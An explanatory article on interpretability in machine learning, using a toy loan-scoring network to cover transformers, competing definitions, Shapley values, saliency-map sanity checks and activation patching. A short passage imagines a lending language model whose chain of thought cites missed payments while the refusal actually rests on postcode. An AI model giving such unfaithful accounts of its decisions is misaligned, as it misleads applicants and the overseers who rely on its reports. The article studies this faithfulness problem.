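# Interpretability: the technical sense for neural networks and the wider sense for institutions, finance and media

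## Neural networks and the two meanings of interpretability

In machine learning, interpretability means understanding how a model produces its outputs or decisions. The term is most often used for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and some credit scoring, because engineers can build a network that works well without knowing how it works. Some writers also ask whether anyone can understand how a government agency, a financial market or a news system arrives at its results. Unlike this wider question, the technical one requires a little mathematics, starting with what a neural network does to its input.

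### From input to output

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it in stages, and outputs another list or a single number. Suppose a bank uses a very small one to score loan applications. One applicant earns 40,000 dollars a year, missed two payments last year and has lived at the same address for one year. The input is 0.4, 2 and 1, with income measured in units of 100,000 dollars.

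The basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. (Other functions can replace this cut at zero, but it is a common choice and the simplest.) Say the bank's network has two neurons:

- Neuron A multiplies income by −1, missed payments by 1.5 and years at the address by −0.5. The sum is −0.4 + 3 − 0.5 = 2.1, so it passes on 2.1.
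- Neuron B uses 2, −1 and 0.5. The sum is 0.8 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.7, so it passes on 0.

The last step computes the score as 1 − 0.6A + 0.9B, which gives −0.26. The bank lends only if the score is zero or higher, so it refuses the loan.

The eight multipliers and the constant 1 are the network's weights. Strictly, the constant is a "bias", but people usually count it as a weight. Training sets these nine numbers, which then stay the same for every applicant. The 2.1 and the 0 are activations, the numbers the network computes while processing one input, so they change from applicant to applicant. Neurons that process the same input side by side form a layer. Larger networks stack many layers, each working on the activations of the one before.

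The cut at zero lets the effect of one input depend on the others. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, which is an old-fashioned scorecard with fixed points for each factor. Even in this network of nine weights, income has no single effect on the score. For this applicant, each extra 10,000 dollars of income raises the score by 0.06 until income reaches 75,000. Above that, neuron B switches on and the same 10,000 adds 0.24. For an otherwise identical applicant with no missed payments, neuron A is off, neuron B is always on, and 10,000 dollars adds 0.18.

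### Language models

To process text, a language model's software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in the transformer, the design that GPT-3 and later language models use. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

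GPT-3 has 96 layers, and two kinds of block alternate through them. One kind consists of neurons like A and B, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the running vector, and it handles each token separately. The other kind is attention, which moves information from one token to another. An attention block contains several "heads" that run in parallel. For each token $i$, a head first works out what share of its attention, $a_{i,j}$, goes to each token $j$ up to that point in the text, with the shares adding up to 1. Then it computes

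$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

where $x_j$ is the running vector of token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are tables of weights. In words: the head extracts something from each token's vector, mixes the extracts according to the attention shares, and converts the mixture into a vector $h_i$, which it adds to token $i$'s running vector. The shares come from weights too. Two more tables turn each vector into a "query" and a "key", and a token's attention goes mostly to the tokens whose keys best match its query.

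After the last layer, another table of weights turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Elhage and colleagues show what the layers contribute by starting with a transformer that has none. It can only use the present token to guess the next, so at best it reproduces common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Adding a single layer of attention lets a word much earlier in the text change the guess.

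Lenders now use transformers, which are no longer limited to text. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reported in September that the lender Affirm had begun using a transformer-based model at US checkouts. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. According to Chime's *From Tabular to Transformers*, the financial company has done something similar with four of its production models, including the one that predicts loan defaults. These models take a sequence of account events as input, much as a language model takes a sequence of words.

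### What training leaves behind

A training program, not a person, sets the weights, which usually start as random numbers. The network processes an example, such as a past loan whose outcome the bank knows, and a formula measures how far off the output was. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

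Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the error formula and the nudging procedure, but not what the neurons end up computing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts current AI systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to his colleague Chris Olah. Their developers set the conditions for growth but do not design the structure that results. Amodei adds that people understand many other systems in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, the development of the brain, and economies.

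Whoever holds a network can print out every weight and record every activation for every applicant, so access is not the difficulty. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to that of a programmer who tries to recover readable source code from the long string of machine instructions in a compiled program. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the task look a little easier than it is, because a compiled program usually comes from source code that some person wrote and could explain, and a trained network does not.

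Training may also produce a method that looks nothing like what a person would have written. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add and carry. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers worked out only afterwards. That model was tiny, and its task had a known right answer. In a model with billions of weights and a task like "predict whether this person will repay", there is no obvious place to start reading.

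### One refused loan, three questions

The applicant with the two missed payments asks why the bank refused the loan. She could mean several things, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

She could be asking what the model computed. For the invented network, the complete answer is that neuron A gave 2.1, neuron B gave 0, and the score was −0.26. For a real network, the answer would have to identify which parts of her file mattered and how the network used them to produce the score. Banks have a motive to use models for which that is hard, because such models can rank borrowers by risk more accurately, and on a large loan book the difference is worth a lot of money. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Given one borrower who defaulted and one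 who did not, a simple scoring formula ranked the defaulter as riskier 73.4% of the time, while a neural network did so 79.2% of the time.

Or she could be asking what rule or reason the bank relied on. The network produced −0.26, but somebody at the bank chose zero as the cut-off, and the weights don't show why. The law mostly deals with this second question. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a refused applicant the right to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or a failing score.

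The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored, but it does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether one year was too short. So the bank can send an accurate and lawful notice that explains almost nothing about the model's computation.

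Under the commentary, lenders can also choose which reasons to give by finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. The rule permits other methods if they give substantially similar results. The commentary's method works naturally for a scorecard, where each factor earns its own points. In the two-neuron network, income has no points of its own because its effect depends on the missed payments, so a lender would first need a way to divide up the score. In a *CUSTOMER Q&A* on the website of Plaid, which supplies financial data to lenders, one credit practitioner called explainability the biggest bottleneck for transformers in lending.

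Sometimes the reason for a decision lies outside the model. If an application passes the automatic score but a loan officer turns it down, the CFPB commentary requires the reasons given to come from the officer's review. European law also focuses on the procedure. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that she was owed an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

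Third, she could be asking how the credit system came to work this way, including why lenders judge people by their missed payments and addresses at all, and why some groups have worse-looking files than others. Alcarva's simple formula did not use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, yet it approved members of a disadvantaged group at about two-thirds of the rate for other applicants. The neural network approved them at only 58% of the rate for others. An analyst could trace that gap back through the weights to particular inputs, but explaining why those inputs differ between the groups requires studying wages, housing and past lending, which are outside the network.

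Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some "why" questions about a model's output need this sort of answer, which they call socio-structural. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it. Mary got the A because her final was the best in the class and the teacher had allowed only one. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" is not enough to explain it, because three students could have done that and two of them would still have missed out. A bank that has capped its lending for the quarter is in a similar position. It may refuse an applicant whose file is good, and the explanation may have more to do with the cap and the other applicants than with her.

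### Two working definitions

In the technical sense, interpretability means understanding how a machine-learning model produces its outputs or decisions. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives nearly the same definition but treats interpretability as a matter of degree, based on how well people can follow how an AI system reaches a decision or prediction. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions but disagree about them.

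The wider sense of interpretability is whether people can understand how a society's large systems, such as institutions, markets and media, produce their results. It covers the question of how the credit system came to work as it does. The bank's own reasons fall between the two senses, because they have to fit what the model scored, but the bank also gives them as an institution and must answer for them.

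The wider sense is a loose family of uses, not an established term. It can describe systems that, unlike neural networks, have no weights to inspect. Writers seldom call it "interpretability" and more often write of legibility, transparency or opacity. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, writes that the impersonality and scale that make such systems powerful also make them "opaque and unaccountable". An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes the legal process itself as opaque, using a notion of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

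## How machine learning defines interpretability

"Understanding how a model produces its outputs" leaves open how much a person has to grasp to count as understanding. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a mortgage applicant called Lucie whose bank hides nothing from her. It shows her a diagram of its network, with 10 layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through to produce a credit score of 550. Neither she nor the bank can still tell whether the low score came from her income, the late payments in her early twenties or the people she follows on Twitter. Computer scientists have disagreed for ten years about what else she would need.

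### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that many papers called a model interpretable without explaining what they meant. Lipton concluded that the word covered several ideas and sorted them into two groups. One group concerns transparency, or how the model itself works, and it has three forms:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
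- It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always arrive at the same solution.

Even a tiny model can have one of these properties without clearly having the others. The two-neuron loan network has only nine weights, so a person can simulate it by hand. Whether it is decomposable is debatable. Neuron A rises with missed payments and falls with income and years at the address, so "signs of trouble" is a fair label. But neuron B weighs the same three inputs in the opposite direction and in different proportions, and is hard to match to an everyday idea. And if the weights came from ordinary training from random starting values, a second run might not produce the same ones.

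Decomposability can also be misleading, because the meaning of a seemingly readable weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may have a positive or negative weight on vaccination, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, which people produce after the fact for a model they cannot understand directly. An explanation can be a written justification, a picture, a few similar past cases, or a simple formula that approximates the model near one input. Lipton notes that human beings are interpretable only in this way. A loan officer, for example, gives a reason for a decision, and colleagues judge whether to believe it without inspecting the officer's neurons.

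### Understandable to whom

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs it. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't, because people have tested it thoroughly and trust it. A system needs it when nobody can write down everything the system ought to do. For example, a bank can measure how often its model predicts default correctly, but it can't put a complete definition of fair lending into the error formula, so someone has to look at how the model decides.

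Because the definition depends on people, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three tests that rely on experiments with people, each cheaper and less direct than the last. The first and most demanding has experts do the real task. For the loan model, loan officers would work through actual applications, and the researcher would check whether the explanations helped them catch more mistakes, ideally compared with explanations written by a human colleague. The second gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and a new input, or saying what would need to change for the output to change. The third involves no new experiments with people and scores the explanation on a stand-in, such as the number of rules it contains. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people cope better with fewer rules.

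The word "understandable" is the definition's weak point, because a clear, simple but false account of a model fits the definition as worded. Whether the tests would show that the account is false depends on the task.

### Models understandable by construction

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to avoid that risk by not using post-hoc explanations for serious decisions. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the subject. For example, the designers might limit it to a handful of rules, or require that more missed payments never improve a score. Because the useful restrictions vary by field, Rudin thinks there can never be a single definition of interpretability.

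The argument against explaining black boxes applies when a second, simpler model imitates the original. If the two always agreed, a bank could discard the original and use the simple one, so they must sometimes disagree. If they agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is. This is a good argument against using simple models to stand in for complicated ones, but it has less force against partial statements. "The model ignored your address" can be completely true without reproducing the rest of the model.

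Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input. CORELS, a machine-learning algorithm, produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the three-rule model were about equally accurate on data from Broward County in Florida.

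Rudin says that with meaningful, well-organised data there is often no real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In Alcarva's comparison of lending models, however, the neural network ranked borrowers clearly better than a simple scoring formula did. Rudin would want to see the best interpretable model that skilled people could build, so this result doesn't refute Rudin's claim, but it does suggest that a bank may have to put in considerable work to avoid the trade-off.

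This approach is harder to apply to language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, accept in *Position* that nobody knows how to make many modern models interpretable by design and that post-hoc methods are often the only option. A month later, the company Guide Labs described an attempt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model with eight billion weights and an extra stage just before the output. This stage breaks the model's internal vector into contributions from named concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, plus an unnamed part. The contributions add up exactly to the score for each candidate word. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. However, the interpretable stage comes only at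 the end, so the transformer layers that determine which concepts apply still need a separate explanation.

### Explainability, transparency and prediction

Researchers don't agree on how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions in the literature: some writers think a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some think explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, and they tended to treat explainability as the broader term. Zhong proposes that interpretability is how much an observer can understand, while explainability is about constructing an account and communicating it to someone. Under these definitions,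 an engineer could understand a model but be very bad at explaining it to an applicant.

Transparency is ambiguous too, because Lipton uses the word more strictly than most people do. In everyday use, a company is transparent if it publishes its model. Lucie's bank did that, but she learned nothing. Conversely, Rudin says COMPAS's documentation suggests a fairly simple model that people could understand if the company didn't keep it secret. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the release of code, weights and training records as only one part of what full understanding requires.

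Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from interpreting it. Someone who has watched a lender for years may predict its refusals well without knowing anything about its software. Rudin gives a more worrying example. Criminal history and age correlate with race in US data, so an imitation that uses race could predict a risk model's outputs quite accurately but give the wrong reason for them, because the original does not use race. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes prediction in its definition of interpretability, but it requires the person to predict the behaviour from the model's structure alone, which rules out both cases.

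### Shapley values on a loan

The lender in the previous section needed a way to divide a score among factors that affect one another. A common method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP.

A hypothetical model uses only income and debt to estimate an applicant's probability of approval. For an applicant with average income and average debt, it gives 0.50. For one particular applicant, it gives 0.10. With her income and average debt, it gives 0.40, and with her debt and average income, it gives 0.30. The task is to divide the drop of 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.10, between income and debt.

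The difficulty is that the order matters. If income goes in first, it takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10, and debt then accounts for −0.30. If debt goes in first, it accounts for −0.20, and income then takes the probability from 0.30 to 0.10, which is −0.20. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \frac{-0.10 - 0.20}{2} = -0.15, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \frac{-0.30 - 0.20}{2} = -0.25$$

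The two sum to −0.40, as they should. For any set of features $F$, with $v(S)$ as the model's output when it has only the features in $S$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee argue for using Shapley values by proving that they are the only attributions that add up to the output, give nothing to a missing feature, and never reduce a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

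So the applicant learns that debt counted for more than income, on average over the orders. She doesn't learn that the two made each other worse. Separately they cost 0.10 and 0.20, which makes 0.30, and the other 0.10 appears only when they occur together. The method splits that evenly and hides it. It also can't tell her what to do. Here are three invented models that all give 0.50 for the average applicant and all produce the same explanation:

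| Model | Her income, average debt | Average income, her debt | Her income and debt | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

If a raise brings her income up to average and her debt stays the same, her chance rises from 0.10 to 0.30 under the original model and to 0.50 under the second. It doesn't change under the third, even though income supposedly lowered it by 0.15.

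Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers any method, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the change in output and which treats a feature on its own when the model has no interactions. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a person who relies on these shares can't be sure of beating random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise the output. This is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to linear models, but they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend instead running the model again with the higher income to see how the output changes.

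Other choices also affect the numbers. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can be "absent" in two senses. To replace the applicant's debt, the analyst can use debts from applicants in general or debts typical of people with the applicant's income. The two approaches give the same result only if income and debt are unrelated, which they rarely are. Attribution methods also rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

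*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension that partly fixes this by giving combinations of features their own shares. In the loan example, income would get −0.10, debt −0.20 and the pair −0.10. With 20 features, however, a complete account would need about a million terms.

Shapley values are calculated from a network's outputs, without using its weights or activations, so two networks that reach the same answers by different routes get identical Shapley values. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest thinking of such explanations as statistics. A Shapley value is a kind of average, and people can misread an average even when it is correct.

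### When a plausible picture is unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system computed, and plausible if it looks or sounds right to a person. The classic demonstration that these properties differ involves saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output.

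Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down until all the weights were random, and they made the maps again at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it had memorised them. It matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should look very different after the weights are randomised, or when the network is trained on shuffled labels instead of correct ones.

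Plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were randomized. Some other methods fell in between. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

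Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any network. The results looked strikingly similar, which explains why the failures had been hard to notice. Some methods in effect multiply the gradient by the image, so the shape of the bird shows up even if the gradient is noise. A person who sees the bird in the map then concludes that the network relied on it.

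A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. So the 2018 experiments don't settle which method is best. Judging maps by eye is still unreliable, because the maps from randomized networks looked convincing.

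Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network used, not how it used them. Rudin shows one photo of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look nearly identical.

### Two hard cases

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 30,000 dollars, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A tree with three questions per applicant has at most seven questions in total, and anyone can read all of it. A full tree with twelve questions per applicant has 4,095 questions and 4,096 possible endings, and it is less clear whether a tree that large is still interpretable.

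The big tree is decomposable in Lipton's sense, because each question in it is as clear as before. It is less clear whether the tree is simulatable, since running it for one applicant takes twelve steps but nobody can hold all 4,095 questions in mind. Lipton accordingly suggests separating the size of a model from the work needed to run it once. Judged by size, a large tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the nine-weight loan network is certainly easier to take in than this tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) deals with this problem by limiting the depth of its trees before it counts them as simulatable.

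Rudin also allows that a large logical model can give small explanations. The refused applicant could get her twelve answers, and they would be faithful because they are exactly what the model used. That may be enough for her, but not for a regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats some group badly, because the unfairness could be in any of the thousands of branches her application never reached. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the big tree has local interpretability, which concerns one decision, but mostly lacks global interpretability, which concerns general patterns.

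The other hard case is a language model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Suppose a lender's model writes that it is refusing an applicant because of two missed payments, when the refusal was actually based on her postcode. The text is a poor guide to the decision even though it comes before the answer. A language model takes its own words back in as input, so the written reasoning can influence what follows, but nothing forces the answer to depend on the reasons given. Madsen and colleagues make the same point. In 2016 Lipton noted the problem in systems that learned to imitate human explanations, which may be plausible without describing the decision. Lipton thought people did this too, and mentioned admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real cause is discrimination.

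This model isn't transparent in any of Lipton's senses, and its post-hoc explanation is false. The explanation still meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because the text is understandable. Their prediction test might also miss the error. If people in that postcode tend to miss payments, readers who believe the text will usually predict the decision correctly. A better test is to remove the missed payments from the file, leave the postcode, and see whether the refusal stands. That would reveal the error in this case, but there is no standard test for the general case. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought.

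### Whether the field has settled

Machine learning has no agreed definition of interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that there is no consensus even on what an explanation is. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, just 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, since only 25 of the model's answers were checked and 88% of those were right, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for that to matter much. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good.

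Researchers also disagree about whether a general definition is possible. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question and tries to supply them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues against the view that no universal mathematical definition will exist because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. It replies that the lack of a formal definition has made the field incoherent. That may be true, but it only shows that a definition would be useful. The big decision tree makes a single standard hard to set, since the same model is clear enough for the applicant but not for the regulator.

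In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) prefer to judge interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. People can check this, but it can't replace faithfulness, at least for the loan applicant. If the lender tells her that missed payments caused the refusal when the real cause was her postcode, she has something definite to act on, but she will spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

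## What makes an explanation mechanistic

Shapley values and saliency maps can show an applicant which inputs mattered, but not how the network combined them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and the effects they have on one another. At least, that is one meaning of the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word "mechanistic":

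- The narrow technical use covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- The broad technical use covers any research that examines weights or activations.
- The narrow cultural use covers the work of one research community, whatever its methods.
- The broad cultural use covers all AI interpretability research, especially on language models.

The cultural uses arose partly by accident. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. (A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.) Olah's group studied image networks at first. When it turned to language models a year later, computational linguists had been linking the behaviour of such models to particular layers and neurons since about 2016, without calling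 their work mechanistic. A separate community, motivated largely by AI safety, formed around the new term. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term attracted money and attention, so many of the linguists now use it too.

A probe is a small second model trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability but often counts as part of it today. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it, so probing alone doesn't satisfy the narrow technical definition.

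That definition is close to what philosophers of science mean by a mechanism, roughly a set of parts whose activities, organised in a particular way, produce some phenomenon. In the two-neuron loan network, the parts are neurons A and B. Their activities are weighting the inputs, adding them up and cutting the sum off at zero. They are organised so that both receive the same three inputs and contribute to the same score. The generalisation "The bank usually refuses people with missed payments" may be reliable, but it doesn't describe a mechanism.

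Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into four conditions. A mechanistic explanation has to be about the network and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. The imitation models that Rudin criticises fail the second condition, because their rules needn't correspond to anything in the original model.

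Some researchers also require an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field, including its best-known discovery in language models, the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", an induction head helps to predict "B" by attending to the token that followed an earlier "A". The head is a real causal part of the model, but identifying it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or turns the head's output into a prediction.

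### Activation patching

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than brains or economies because a researcher can overwrite any activation, run the rest of the computation, and see what happens. The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching, and the loan network is small enough to show the whole procedure.

The refused applicant has two missed payments. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and address but no missed payments. For her, neuron A gives 0, neuron B gives 1.3, and the score is 2.17, so the bank lends. To test neuron A, a researcher would:

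1. run the network on the approved applicant and save the activations;
2. run it on the refused applicant, but replace A's activation of 2.1 with the saved 0;
3. let the network finish and compare the new score with the old one.

The score rises from −0.26 to 1.00, which reverses the refusal. The same experiment works for neuron B, and in the other direction:

| Run | A | B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
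| Refused applicant | 2.1 | 0 | −0.26 | Refuse |
| Approved applicant | 0 | 1.3 | 2.17 | Lend |
| Refused applicant, A from the approved run | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Lend |
| Refused applicant, B from the approved run | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.91 | Lend |
| Approved applicant, A from the refused run | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.91 | Lend |
| Approved applicant, B from the refused run | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Lend |

Changing either neuron is enough to reverse the refusal, but changing only one cannot turn the approval into a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this pattern to an OR gate, since the bank lends if A is low or B is high. They call the two directions of patching denoising and noising. Denoising copies an activation from a run with the behaviour of interest into a run without it, and tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies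 in the opposite direction and tests whether the part is necessary. With lending as the behaviour, denoising finds both neurons and noising finds neither. The reverse is true when two parts work only in combination, as in an AND gate.

This makes negative results tricky. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The last two rows of the table show why that is too quick. The decision doesn't change, yet both neurons matter. (A researcher who recorded the score as well as the decision would at least see it fall.)

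In a language model, the two inputs are usually similar sentences, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre sentence, copies them into the Colosseum run one layer at a time, and measures how far the model's output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris". The layers that shift it most process the landmark. If the second sentence were an Italian translation of the first, the same method would find the parts that represent the language. Patching cannot detect parts that respond the same way to both sentences, so its results describe only the difference between the two inputs.

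Whether a component counts as sufficient also depends on its position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Copying in the neuron's activation alone restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects the information the head moved. The neuron is therefore sufficient in the technical sense, even though the circuit also needs the head.

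Some models also have backup parts, which start doing a job when a researcher disables the part that normally does it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original part looked less than a third as important as it was.

Patching one place at a time can completely miss effects that depend on several places at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses for idealised connections and effects described by cubic polynomials. With two places to patch, such a polynomial has ten terms, and single patches can't detect the three (30%) that involve both places. With five places, they can't detect 71.4% of the terms. The paper reports, though, that single patches never missed such effects completely in the cases it tested. Patching places together as well as separately is, in principle,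 a simple remedy.

A cruder experiment, ablation, sets an activation to zero. It needs no second input, but zero may be a value that the neuron never takes in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how misleading ablation can be. In a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the question was. The model relied on that steady signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about particular capitals, so the ablation result is not good evidence that the neurons help to recall them.

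### When an algorithm describes a network

Patching shows that a part of a network matters but not what it computes. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network's arithmetic only if the two respond in the same way to interventions, as well as giving the same outputs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The correct output is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers.

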